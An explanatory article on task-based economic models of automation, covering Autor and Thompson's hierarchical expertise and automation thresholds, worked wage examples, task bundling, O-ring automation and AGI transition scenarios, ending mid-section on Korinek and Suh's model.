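# Hierarchical expertise and automation thresholds in task-based models of labour

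## Tasks, expertise and the automation threshold

Task-based models treat production as a set of separate tasks, each of which a firm assigns to either a worker or a machine. A task is a unit of work that produces part of an output, such as checking a bank statement against a ledger or fitting the brakes on a car. Economists use these models to work out how employment and pay change when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. Many of the models also rank the tasks. Each worker can do the tasks up to a certain rank and none above it, and machines can do the tasks up to a threshold that rises as technology improves. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) states these two ideas as formal assumptions and names them hierarchical expertise and hierarchical automation.

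### Why economists split work into tasks

Economists used to study technology and wages mainly through a single production function, a formula relating an economy's total output to its total capital and labour. In the simplest version, the Cobb–Douglas function in Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, technological change cannot alter labour's share of income. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *AI and jobs* that this was too rigid, because labour's share fell across the advanced economies from the 1980s and wage gaps widened between jobs within the same industry. Later production functions let capital replace labour more or less easily and split workers into high-skilled and low-skilled, but they still treated the ease of replacement as a fixed fact about technology. Yet the work within an occupation can change, as it did when bank tellers moved from handling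 cash to serving customers and radiologists moved from reading film towards planning interventions.

A task-based model describes production as a set of tasks. Most modellers treat a worker and a machine as perfect substitutes within a task, so the firm uses the cheaper one. The firm needs all of the tasks to be done; a finished car, for example, needs both a welded chassis and brakes. Automation moves a task from people to machines, and the model is used to work out how this affects everyone who works on the remaining tasks.

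Autor's (2024) lecture slides, *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise*, give a compact version of the task-based model. Tasks lie on a line from 0 to 1, and machines do those up to a point I, the automation threshold. If every task takes an equal share of spending, labour's share of income is 1 − I, and the wage is W = (1 − I) × Y / L, where Y is output and L is the number of workers.

For example, in a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, output consists of ten equally weighted tasks. Machines do the bottom four, so I is 0.4. Output is worth $3,000 an hour, of which workers receive 60 per cent, or $18 each. The rest pays for a fixed stock of machines that rent for $36 an hour each.

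Engineers now build a machine that can do the fifth task, checking bank statements. A worker checks six statements an hour and the machine checks 24. Suppose the machine could also answer client queries, at three an hour against a worker's two. Firms would still use it only for statements, because a statement costs $3 by hand and $1.50 by machine, while a query costs $9 by hand and $12 by machine. Although the machine is faster at both tasks, people have a comparative advantage in queries, meaning that they are relatively better at them. Firms assign tasks according to relative costs, so people can keep working alongside machines that outperform them at everything.

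When machines take over checking the statements, labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent. If output stayed the same, the wage would fall from $18 to $15. Economists call this fall in the demand for labour the displacement effect. But the workers who used to check statements now help with the other five tasks, and with the same stock of machines output rises by about 5 per cent, to $3,150, which brings the wage to $15.75. The extra 75 cents comes from the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks when automation makes output cheaper.

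So the workers in this economy produce more and earn less. To hold the wage at $18, output would have to rise by 20 per cent, which would require a machine that checks statements about fifteen times as fast as a person. This one is four times as fast. Autor's slides call technologies "so-so" when their displacement effect outweighs their productivity effect. The required rise in output also grows with the threshold. A step from 0.4 to 0.5 removes a sixth of labour's share, but a step from 0.8 to 0.9 removes half of it, and output would have to double to compensate. Over time, firms buy more machines and improve the ones they have, which raises the demand for labour and somewhat offsets the loss. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, a summary of the framework, treats these offsets as incomplete.

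Labour's share also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose no task changes hands, but machine-made tasks become half as expensive relative to the tasks people do. With an elasticity of one, as in the example so far, buyers use twice as much of the cheaper tasks and people still receive 60 per cent of spending. With an elasticity of one half, buyers have little use for extra machine output without more human work, and labour's share rises to 68 per cent. With an elasticity of two, buyers shift heavily towards the cheaper tasks and labour's share falls to 43 per cent. Better machines therefore help workers most where machine output is a poor replacement for human work.

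Modellers disagree on the elasticity of substitution. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe tasks as strict complements, with an elasticity of zero. Autor and Thompson set the elasticity at one within an occupation and above one between occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also note that published estimates of the elasticity between capital as a whole and labour fall on both sides of one.

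### The two assumptions

Adding expertise lets workers differ, unlike in the example. In his slides, Autor defines expertise as domain-specific knowledge or competency needed to accomplish a particular goal. He argues that it earns anything only if people value the goal and the expertise is scarce. London's black-cab drivers met both conditions until navigation apps let any driver find a way through the city. Their knowledge was as good as before, but it lost much of its market value.

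Autor and Thompson give each task a position t, which runs from below zero up to 1, and each worker i an expertise level e_i between 0 and 1, with equal numbers of workers at every level. Their first assumption, hierarchical expertise, is that worker i can complete task t if and only if e_i ≥ t. Four workers in five can therefore do a task at 0.2, but only one in five can do a task at 0.8. Fewer workers can do the higher tasks, even though expertise is evenly distributed, because more expert workers can also do all the tasks below their level. They can therefore compete for any task a less expert worker does, while less expert workers can't compete for tasks above their own level.

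The second assumption, hierarchical automation, is that machines take over expert tasks in order, starting with those that require the least expertise. A single number I between 0 and 1 describes the state of automation. Capital can complete the tasks in the interval (0, I], and an advance in automation is a rise in I. People do the tasks on either side of that interval. Expert tasks above I still need a worker with enough expertise. Tasks at or below zero are generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, which nearly any adult can do and which machines never take over in the model. Autor and Thompson explain that generic tasks require almost no training but draw on sophisticated human abilities that are still at the frontier of automation.

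Hierarchical expertise and hierarchical automation are independent assumptions, so evidence against one does not count against the other. The first describes how people differ, and the second describes the order in which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson note that their general model allows tasks to be automated in any order. They chose the bottom-up order to capture the idea that automation reaches into increasingly specialised abilities, but their own leading example departs from it. They find that computers mostly removed the more expert tasks of inventory clerks, such as flagging items priced below a government support level, and left counting and stocking.

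Ranking all workers on a single ladder of expertise is also a simplification, since a plumber and a pharmacist can each do things the other cannot. Autor and Thompson hold that the hierarchy is essential and that the single dimension only makes the model tractable. With several kinds of expertise, the ladder becomes a partial ordering, in which some workers cannot be ranked against each other.

### Where the ladder came from

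Economists ordered tasks well before 2025, but what the order measured has changed. In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) trace the first task-based model to David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998) then built the idea into a theory of growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. The paper studies inventions that reduce the labour a firm needs but increase the capital it needs, and shows that only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries. In this model, a firm buys a machine only where workers are expensive enough, so the automation threshold depends on wages as well as on what machines can do. Once the firm buys the machine, people in the remaining tasks work with more capital and become more productive, so wages rise and the next machine becomes worth buying.

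Nakamura and Zeira point out that Zeira's model had two awkward implications. Labour's share of income went to zero in the long run, and there was no Solow residual, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital cannot explain. They address both by adding a steady supply of new tasks for people. They then show that unemployment caused by automation tends to zero over time, but they assume that labour's share never falls to zero, which a pessimist about automation would dispute. They rank tasks by how much the machine costs, and skill plays no part in the ranking. One worker produces one unit of any task, and someone who loses a job to a machine spends a single period searching and then takes up any other.

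Daron Acemoglu and David Autor added skill to the ordering of tasks in a 2011 handbook chapter. They placed tasks on a line and sorted low-, medium- and high-skilled workers along it. Anyone could do any task, but more skilled workers had a comparative advantage in more complex tasks, so each group worked on its own stretch of the line, with boundaries that depended on wages. Machines could replace workers anywhere on the line, but Acemoglu and Autor were most interested in the middle, where computers took over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down.

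The threshold I in its present form comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). Tasks run from N − 1 to N, machines can do those up to I, and labour's productivity relative to that of machines increases with rank. N rises as new, more complex versions of existing tasks appear, and the oldest tasks at the bottom drop out. People have the comparative advantage in the new tasks, and labour's share is N − I. In the small economy above, machines had just taken over the fifth of ten tasks, which cut labour's share to 50 per cent. If one new task appears at the top and the lowest drops out, people do six tasks out of ten and their share returns to 60 per cent.

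Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. If N and I rise at the same rate, labour's share of income stays constant and wages grow at the same rate as productivity.

The evidence on whether new tasks keep up with automation is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer the changes in tasks from industry-level data, so they can estimate the balance between automation and new work but not which level of expertise was automated. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, still give automation and new tasks the central role in recent labour market trends.

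Autor and Thompson's formal model adopts the automation threshold but omits new tasks, and it replaces comparative advantage among workers with a strict cut-off.

### Hard and soft barriers

In Autor and Thompson's production function, an hour of work by person i yields one hour's worth of task t if t is at or below e_i, and zero if it is above. This hard cut-off is a strong assumption, because however low the wage, it is never worthwhile to hire someone for a task above their expertise. Everyone who qualifies for a task does it equally well, so extra expertise brings no advantage on lower tasks. By contrast, less skilled workers in Acemoglu and Autor's chapter produce less at complex tasks but still produce something, so a low enough wage can make up the difference.

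Hard and soft barriers both describe some real work. A bad draft of a report is still useful to whoever has to finish it, whereas a landing that is only partly safe has no value. Law can also make a barrier hard where the work itself does not. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the expertise a job requires can depend on occupational licensing as well as on technology. As evidence that competition runs in one direction, Autor and Thompson cite 2022 estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which workers displaced from routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. That result fits a hard barrier, but it would fit a steep soft one about as well.

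An accountancy practice with five people illustrates the effect of the barrier. Ada is on rung 1, Ben on 2, Cleo on 3, Dev on 4 and Eva on 5. The five tasks, from rung 1 to rung 5, are entering receipts, reconciling statements, preparing annual accounts, resolving tax disputes and structuring a merger. Greeting clients and carrying files is generic work that anyone can do for $8 an hour. Each person does one task, whereas Autor and Thompson's full model bundles several into each occupation. Before any automation, there is only one way to fill all five tasks, because only Eva can handle the merger, which leaves only Dev for the disputes, and so on down to Ada and the receipts.

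Software already enters the receipts, so the threshold is at 1 and Ada does generic work. Ben earns $14, Cleo $20, Dev $30 and Eva $45. The threshold then rises to 2, and software also reconciles the statements. With a hard barrier, Ben cannot prepare accounts at any wage, so he joins Ada in generic work at $8. Cleo, Dev and Eva keep their tasks.

Now suppose the barrier is soft, so that output halves for each rung a person works above their own. Ben can prepare accounts at half Cleo's speed. This would earn him $10 at the initial price of $20, so he does it instead of greeting clients. The extra accounts lower the price to, say, $17, so Ben earns $8.50 and Cleo $17. Ada, at a quarter of Cleo's speed, is still better off doing the generic work. Cleo now bears part of the loss, which fell entirely on Ben under the hard barrier.

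Suppose the hard barrier remains but the order of automation changes, so that software does the receipts and the merger and leaves the statements to Ben. Eva, the most expert person in the office, moves down to the tax disputes, where she competes with Dev. If the price of that work falls from $30 to $24, both of them earn $24. Hierarchical expertise still holds, because everyone can do exactly what they could do before, but the most expert workers bear the loss.

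| Worker (rung) | Software does task 1 | Tasks 1 and 2, hard barrier | Tasks 1 and 2, soft barrier | Tasks 1 and 5, hard barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (1) | Generic work, $8 | Generic work, $8 | Generic work, $8 | Generic work, $8 |
| Ben (2) | Statements, $14 | Generic work, $8 | Accounts at half speed, $8.50 | Statements, $14 |
| Cleo (3) | Accounts, $20 | Accounts, $20 | Accounts, $17 | Accounts, $20 |
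| Dev (4) | Disputes, $30 | Disputes, $30 | Disputes, $30 | Disputes, $24 |
| Eva (5) | Merger, $45 | Merger, $45 | Merger, $45 | Disputes, $24 |

The figures leave out the productivity effect, which would raise the pay of workers whose tasks become more valuable when other tasks become cheaper. They also assume that people can change jobs instantly. Most task models do the same, since they compare the economy before and after a change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count this among the framework's main limitations, because displaced workers go through periods of unemployment and their skills may not match the available jobs.

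Ben and Ada can only move down to simpler tasks unless someone teaches them the next level of expertise, and the threshold model doesn't explain how anyone learns it. Cleo keeps her task whether the barrier is hard or soft, but in one of those cases she earns less for it. Eva loses hers because the software jumped from the first level straight to the fifth. The rival accounts of the hierarchy disagree about Cleo's and Eva's cases, specifically whether people keep the most complex tasks as machines improve and, if they do, whether keeping them pays.

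## The expertise model: who gains and who loses as the threshold rises

Each person in the accountancy practice did one task, but few real jobs are like that. Eva, who structures mergers, would also greet her clients and file her own travel claims. Autor and Thompson's full model gives each occupation a range of tasks, from generic ones up to its hardest, and requires each worker to do all of them except those that machines have taken over. They call this task bundling. It affects who gains and who loses, because automating a task may also remove the barrier that kept other people out of the job.

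Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, illustrate the barrier with two jobs that are both about preventing collisions. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Nearly any adult could learn to be a crossing guard in a day. If software took over the controller's expert judgements and left only the radio calls, nearly any adult could do that job too, and its pay would fall.

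### A job as a range of tasks

The generic tasks lie between −θ and 0 on the task line, where θ (theta) is a number above 1 that sets how much generic work there is. Autor and Thompson label each occupation by its hardest task, φ (phi), and assume that the occupation combines all the tasks from θ(φ − 1) up to φ. It therefore contains φ units of expert work and θ(1 − φ) units of generic work. Occupations with a higher φ have less generic work.

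Autor and Thompson do not model why jobs combine tasks in this way. They suggest that splitting the tasks would require too much communication, or that the tasks must be done in the same place or at the same time. Their example is the travel claim. Nobody manages receipts for a living, but a professional can't fully delegate the task because only she knows why she spent the money. In earlier task models, comparative advantage assigned each task to a single skill group. With bundling, people with very different levels of expertise do the same task as part of different jobs.

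A worker's output is a geometric average of the amounts of each task, so the amounts multiply and a single zero reduces the whole product to zero. A worker who can't do the hardest remaining task produces nothing in that job, however good she is at the others. A worker who can do it spreads her time evenly over the tasks that machines don't do, and the firm spreads its machines evenly over the rest. Output per worker is then

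y = (1 / (1 − α))^(1 − α) × (ηk / α)^α

where k is the number of machines per worker, and η (eta) is how many times as productive as a person a machine is at a task. The capital share α is the fraction of the job's tasks that machines do:

α(φ) = min{φ, I} / (θ(1 − φ) + φ)

The first factor in the output formula is the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks. If machines do half the job, the worker can spend twice as long on each remaining task. The second factor is the machines' contribution. The worker's expertise appears in neither factor, because it only determines whether she can enter the occupation. She can enter if φ is no higher than her expertise, or if φ is no higher than the threshold I, because then machines do all of the occupation's expert tasks.

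For example, if θ = 1.5, an occupation at φ = 0.4 consists of 0.4 units of expert work and 0.9 of generic work, and one at φ = 0.8 consists of 0.8 units of expert work and 0.3 of generic work. When the threshold is 0.3, machines do 0.3 units of the work in each.

| Occupation | Threshold | Capital share | Workers qualified | Labour time on expert tasks | Labour time on generic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
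| φ = 0.4 | I = 0.3 | 23.1% | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| φ = 0.4 | I = 0.6 | 30.8% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| φ = 0.8 | I = 0.3 | 27.3% | 20% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| φ = 0.8 | I = 0.6 | 54.5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

When the threshold passes 0.4, the lower occupation opens to everyone. The higher occupation stays closed to four workers in five, and machines come to do more than half of it. Its workers keep the hardest tasks, those between 0.6 and 0.8, and the share of their time spent on these rises from 25 to 40 per cent. But the share they spend on all expert work falls from 62.5 to 40 per cent, because machines have taken the easier expert tasks. They spend the rest of their time on generic work. Because machines take only the middle band of tasks, a consultant surgeon in this position would operate more, fill in fewer charts and spend longer talking to patients' families.

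### Pay on either side of the threshold

Each worker takes the best-paid occupation open to her. By Autor and Thompson's Proposition 1, every worker above the threshold therefore takes the most expert occupation she can do, the one whose hardest task matches her own level of expertise. Workers at or below the threshold spread across the occupations that no longer contain any expert work for people, which Autor and Thompson call inexpert. These all pay the same wage because anyone can move between them.

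Experts take the hardest job they can do because it uses the most capital and therefore pays the most. Since θ is above 1, the capital share rises with φ, so productive machines add more to output in the more expert occupations. Without machines, everyone in the model would earn the same, because it has equal numbers of workers at every level and values every occupation equally. Expertise starts to earn a premium only when machines arrive and only some people can do the jobs that use them most.

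Proposition 2 is that an occupation just above the threshold pays distinctly more than one just below it. Proposition 3 is that an occupation's pay rises as I approaches φ, falls suddenly when I reaches φ, and then rises again along with pay in the other inexpert occupations. Corollaries 2 and 3 describe employment in the occupation, which stays constant until I reaches φ and then jumps as less expert workers enter. It then shrinks because occupations that became inexpert more recently use more capital and draw workers away.

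Autor and Thompson plot these paths for θ = 1.5, an elasticity of substitution between occupations of 4, machines 15 times as productive as people, and one unit of capital per worker. Solving the model with the same values gives the following figures, where a wage of 1 is what everyone would earn without machines.

| | I = 0.3 | I just below 0.4 | I = 0.4 | I = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a worker with expertise 0.2 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.51 |
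| Wage of a worker with expertise 0.4 | 2.45 | 2.92 | 2.07 | 2.51 |
| Wage of a worker with expertise 0.8 | 2.81 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 4.65 |
| Employment in occupation 0.4 (start = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Total output per worker | 3.17 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 6.57 |
| Labour's share of income | 76% | 68% | 68% | 52% |

The worker at 0.4 gets a 19 per cent raise as the threshold approaches her occupation, then loses 29 per cent of her pay when it arrives. She could not have predicted the loss from her wage. With the threshold at 0.3, she spends only a tenth of her time on expert tasks, yet she earns 35 per cent more than workers in inexpert occupations, because that tenth is enough to keep them out of her occupation. Just before the threshold reaches her, she spends almost no time on expert tasks, but her premium has grown to 41 per cent.

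Her wage later recovers, and when the threshold reaches 0.6 she earns 2.51, slightly more than at 0.3. But the worker at 0.8, who used to earn 15 per cent more than she did, now earns 85 per cent more. Autor lists the crowding of workers into non-expert tasks among the dangers of technologies that displace expertise, and calls it the "Snow Crash scenario". In this economy, the productivity effect still raises the wages of the growing number of workers in inexpert tasks. The owners of machines gain most, as the rent on a unit of capital more than quadruples between I = 0.3 and I = 0.6.

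Automation always raises output in the model because it adds a way of doing a task without removing the old one, and firms switch only where the new way is cheaper. Autor and Thompson also show that automation is never Pareto-improving, meaning that it always makes some people worse off. However small the increase in automation, there is always an occupation at the threshold, and its workers lose a premium that depended on keeping others out. Since total output rises, the winners could in principle compensate them, but the model contains no taxes or transfers.

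The expertise model explains how the same technology can help one occupation and harm another that is equally exposed to it. In earlier task models, the effect on a worker depends mainly on how many of her tasks are automated. In Autor and Thompson's model, it depends on which ones. Automating the easiest tasks in her job makes her more productive, while automating the hardest allows less expert workers to do the job too.

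### Changing the assumptions

The assumption of a single ladder of expertise is less restrictive than it looks, at least while machines take over tasks from the bottom. A lawyer whose expert tasks have all been automated can fall back only on inexpert work, because machines have already taken the expert tasks of every occupation below hers. Putting plumbing on a separate ladder would not change this. But if machines took over law before plumbing, a single ladder would let her become a plumber immediately, while separate ladders would not. Autor and Thompson reply that a partial ordering of workers would be enough. This would preserve the barrier to entry, but each ladder would need its own threshold, so a single number I could no longer describe how far automation has progressed.

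In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) drop the hierarchy of expertise but still treat jobs as bundles of tasks. Each worker has a portfolio of separate skills for different tasks and chooses an occupation by comparative advantage. They find that changes in the content of jobs have large and very uneven effects on earnings. In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone in an expert occupation earns the same, but here two people in the same occupation can fare differently. When software does the bookkeeping, for example, an accountant who is good with clients gains, while a colleague whose strength was bookkeeping loses.

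How much this matters depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers (*Automation Experiments and Inequality*, 2026) model workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it to the technology. The effect on inequality depends on how workers' skills correlate across tasks and how those skills compare with the technology's. In many of their cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. A ladder of expertise in effect assumes a strong positive correlation, so it describes a profession with formal grades better than the labour market as a whole.

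Generic tasks are the weakest part of the model for long-run forecasts. Because every occupation contains some generic tasks, no occupation ever disappears in the model. Autor and Thompson report four that nearly disappeared between 1980 and 2018: telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe and milling machine operators, and textile machine operators. They attribute these declines to both automation and trade, and acknowledge that they contradict the model. If machines could also do generic tasks, the capital share of every inexpert occupation would rise to 100 per cent, and the workers pooled there would have no other occupation to move to. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) extends their scenarios as far as the complete obsolescence of human labour, but the model is better suited to a period in which robots still struggle with tasks that most adults find easy.

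The fixed stock of capital works against workers. Autor and Thompson note that if firms could buy more machines as the technology improved, average wages would generally rise. With a fixed stock, they have to assume that machines are productive enough for experts' wages to rise as I does. Their sufficient condition, for every threshold up to a maximum Ī, is

η > (L / K) × (Ī / (1 − Ī)) × exp[(1/ρ − Ī) / (1 − Ī)]

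where L is the number of workers, K is the stock of capital, and ρ = (λ − 1)/λ, with λ the elasticity of substitution between occupations. With the values in the wage table, machines must be about 1.9 times as productive as people to satisfy the condition up to a threshold of 0.3. They must be about 9.4 times as productive up to 0.6, and about 58 times up to 0.8. So the result that the remaining experts gain is partly built in, and it needs ever better machines as the threshold nears the top.

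Such machines are less far-fetched if capital gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson compare their condition with an earlier result by Autor and B. N. Kausik, in which wages rise while labour's share falls if capital is productive enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) addresses the same combination in response to the fear that AI will lower wages by depressing labour's share. Mouton's *Partial Job Automation* also studies jobs made of several tasks, but lets the price of capital fall over time. In his model, automation causes labour polarisation only in the short run, and wage inequality and job losses abate as capital gets cheaper. Cheaper capital would raise the wage to which an overtaken expert falls, but it wouldn't restore the barrier that protected her.

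The assumption that the elasticity between occupations is above 1 favours workers, because buyers then spend more in total on an occupation's output when its price falls. At Autor and Thompson's illustrative value of 4, halving the price raises spending eightfold. At 0.5, spending falls by about 30 per cent. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the aleximas newsletter, illustrates an elasticity below 1 with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can then make ten a day and consumers still want only ten in all, the firm keeps one worker. Experts whose output faces saturated demand would therefore lose out well before the threshold reached them. Autor and Thompson chose the favourable case to show that experts can lose even when buyers respond strongly to lower prices. They accept saturated demand as a plausible alternative explanation for the decline of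 accounting clerks.

### Can firms split the bundle?

Firms have a stronger incentive to break the task-bundling assumption than any other. With the threshold at 0.6, a worker with expertise of 0.8 spends 60 per cent of her time on generic tasks, and her employer pays 4.65 for work that others would do for 2.51. If the firm could hand those tasks to inexpert workers at no cost, it would cut its wage bill for the job by 28 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at a threshold of 0.3. As automation raises the threshold, firms gain more from separating the remaining expert tasks from the generic ones. At 0.6, separating them would give each expert two and a half times as many hours for expert tasks, which would make her expertise less scarce.

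Some firms already divide work this way, as when a law firm employs paralegals. But reorganising jobs can be very slow. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, yet AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. The operators' work was connected to nearly every other activity in the business, so replacing them meant changing those activities too. A bundle can therefore delay automation for a very long time without preventing it.

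Economists have since proposed reasons why the bundles exist. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. A lawyer who reads the contracts herself, for example, may argue better in court. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or no output, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because it then becomes efficient to use the machines fully. In Autor and Thompson's model, by contrast, every rise in the threshold immediately raises output.

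In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), firms choose the bundles themselves. Production is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone or with AI's help, or AI can do it entirely as part of a "chain" of neighbouring steps. Firms group the steps into tasks and jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination. Suppose that each step takes a person eight minutes, and that briefing the AI and checking its work takes ten minutes however many steps it does. Automating a single step wastes two minutes, while automating three in a row saves fourteen. The firm may therefore give the AI a middle step that a person does better, because taking that step back would break the chain. The division of work can thus depart from comparative advantage, which decides who does what in the standard task model.

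Demirer and colleagues find evidence that supports three predictions of this theory. Steps that AI carries out tend to occur next to each other, AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out a neighbouring one, and jobs in which the exposed steps are scattered use AI less. These patterns suggest that a task's position in a workflow affects when machines take it over, whatever its rank. They also weaken the assumption that a job's bundle of tasks is fixed, since firms in this theory redraw jobs as AI improves. But they don't imply that firms can split jobs freely, because the handover costs that protect scattered tasks from AI also discourage an employer from splitting off an expert's generic tasks.

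### Jobs in which every task has to go right

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes a stronger link between tasks. It builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours she spends on it. If she divides her time evenly, output is (ah/n)^n. If machines take over *k* tasks at quality *q*, she divides the same *h* hours evenly among the other n − k tasks, and output becomes q^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

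Suppose a worker does five tasks, each at quality 1, and output is the product of these qualities, so output is 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, she has 25 per cent more time for each of the other four, and output rises to 1.25^4, or 2.44. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. Because of it, the machine could do its task at 41 per cent of her original quality without reducing output below 1. The effect also makes adoption lumpy. Automating two tasks raises output to 4.63, so the second machine adds more than the first. If each machine cost 1.7 units of output to rent, a firm would lose money by automating one task but make money by automating two. It would therefore automate neither until it could automate both, even if the technology had improved smoothly.

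Output peaks at 6.25 with three tasks automated, then falls to 5 with four and 1 with all five. A worker who concentrates on two tasks does them far better than this machine can. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, because automation increases the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. They also argue that AI exposure indices, which average the risk across a job's tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

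Autor and Thompson's output formula contains a milder version of the same effect. Their worker also concentrates on fewer tasks, but her output is an average of the tasks rather than a product, so doubling the quality of five equally important tasks doubles output instead of multiplying it by 32. The models differ more on entry. In the O-ring model, the worker is equally productive at every task, so the firm gains as much from automating the hardest task as from automating any other. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating the hardest task also lets many more people do the job, which lowers its pay. Gans and Goldfarb leave out this effect.

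The two approaches also differ on what happens to a job when its expert work is automated. In Autor and Thompson's model, an occupation that loses its last expert task hires more people at lower pay, because the generic tasks remain. The aleximas essay, which applies the O-ring model to current jobs, discusses occupations with few tasks and little generic work. Other people load long-haul trucks and plan their routes, so hardly any of the driver's job remains if a machine can drive. The incentive to automate is also stronger in such jobs. A $10 million investment that automates the only remaining task in a job saves the whole wage bill, while the same investment in a job with nineteen other tasks still leaves the employer needing the worker. A truck driver and an inventory clerk might therefore both lose their most expert task, and employment would fall in the first occupation and rise in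 the second.

### What happens when AI takes only some of the tasks

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, provide the most direct evidence that tasks bundled in a job stay together. In their model, a worker whose employer automates one task moves her time to the others. Two quantities then determine the firm's demand for her occupation. Demand falls with the average exposure of the occupation's tasks to AI, and rises with the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks, because the worker then has other tasks to do. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the contrast with automatic telephone switching, which took over the operators' core work, and a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who then spend more time on economics.

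To measure exposure, Hampole and colleagues used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm, extracted descriptions of what the applications did, and compared them with the tasks of each occupation. They then tested whether AI replaced work in the exposed tasks, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a task's exposure reduced a firm's relative demand for the related skills by 2 per cent.

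Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison could be misleading. Hampole and colleagues instead relied on firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If a firm's usual universities produced more AI graduates, AI became cheaper for that firm for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A similar increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5 per cent.

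The second estimate bears on the objection to bundling. If firms could split jobs freely, then when workers lost one task, firms could hire fewer people and redistribute the remaining work. The gain from concentrated exposure suggests that many workers instead kept their remaining tasks and became more valuable in them for at least five years. However, the data mostly predate generative AI, and a tool that can do many of an occupation's tasks at once raises average exposure without concentrating it.

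The net effects were small. Within firms, employment in occupations near the top of the pay range, which were among the most exposed, fell by about 3.1 per cent relative to the lowest-paid occupations. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and after Hampole and colleagues accounted for this growth, highly exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 per cent of their employment share over five years. Cooks and waiters also lost employment share, despite little exposure, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

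Autor and Thompson argue that concentration is the wrong measure for predicting pay. Suppose AI takes over one of the five tasks in each of two jobs, the easiest in the first job and the hardest in the second. Average exposure and concentration are the same for both jobs, so workers in both have the same prospects in Hampole and colleagues' model. In Autor and Thompson's model, workers in the first job become scarcer and better paid, while those in the second have to compete with people who previously couldn't do the job.

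## When the threshold can reach the hardest task

In Autor and Thompson's model, people always have work because machines can't do the generic tasks, however far the threshold rises, or the expert tasks above it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, drop the generic tasks and let the threshold rise through the full range of tasks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can perform. In their model, what happens to wages on the way to AGI depends on whether human work has a hardest task, and on how quickly the economy builds machines before the threshold reaches it.

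### A ladder ranked by computation

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to the automation threshold I, which rises exponentially in line with Moore's law, the regular growth of computing power over several decades. Φ(I) is the share of all tasks at or below the threshold. (It has no connection with the lower-case φ that labels occupations in Autor and Thompson's model.)

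This ladder ranks tasks by how difficult they are for machines. In the basic model all workers are identical and any of them can do any task, so a higher rung demands no more expertise than a lower one. Machines therefore take over tasks from the bottom upward by definition, whereas in the expertise model the same order is an assumption that evidence could contradict. But the ladder can't be used to predict who will lose work until someone estimates how much computation each task takes. Clearing a dinner table may well rank above preparing a tax return, since movement and perception are often harder for machines than for people.

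*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, uses the same device. It links computing capacity (compute) to the share of labour tasks that AI can do. One of its parameters is the amount of compute at which that share reaches 100 per cent.

### When labour stops being scarce

In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine produces as much as a worker in any task it can do. Every task contributes to output in the same way, so firms spread their K machines evenly over the automated share Φ and their L workers evenly over the rest. Each automated task gets K/Φ machines and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. If the first number is larger, the tasks that need people are in short supply, and another worker adds more to output than another machine. Labour is then scarce, people work only above the threshold, and the wage exceeds the return on capital. The condition for this is

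K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

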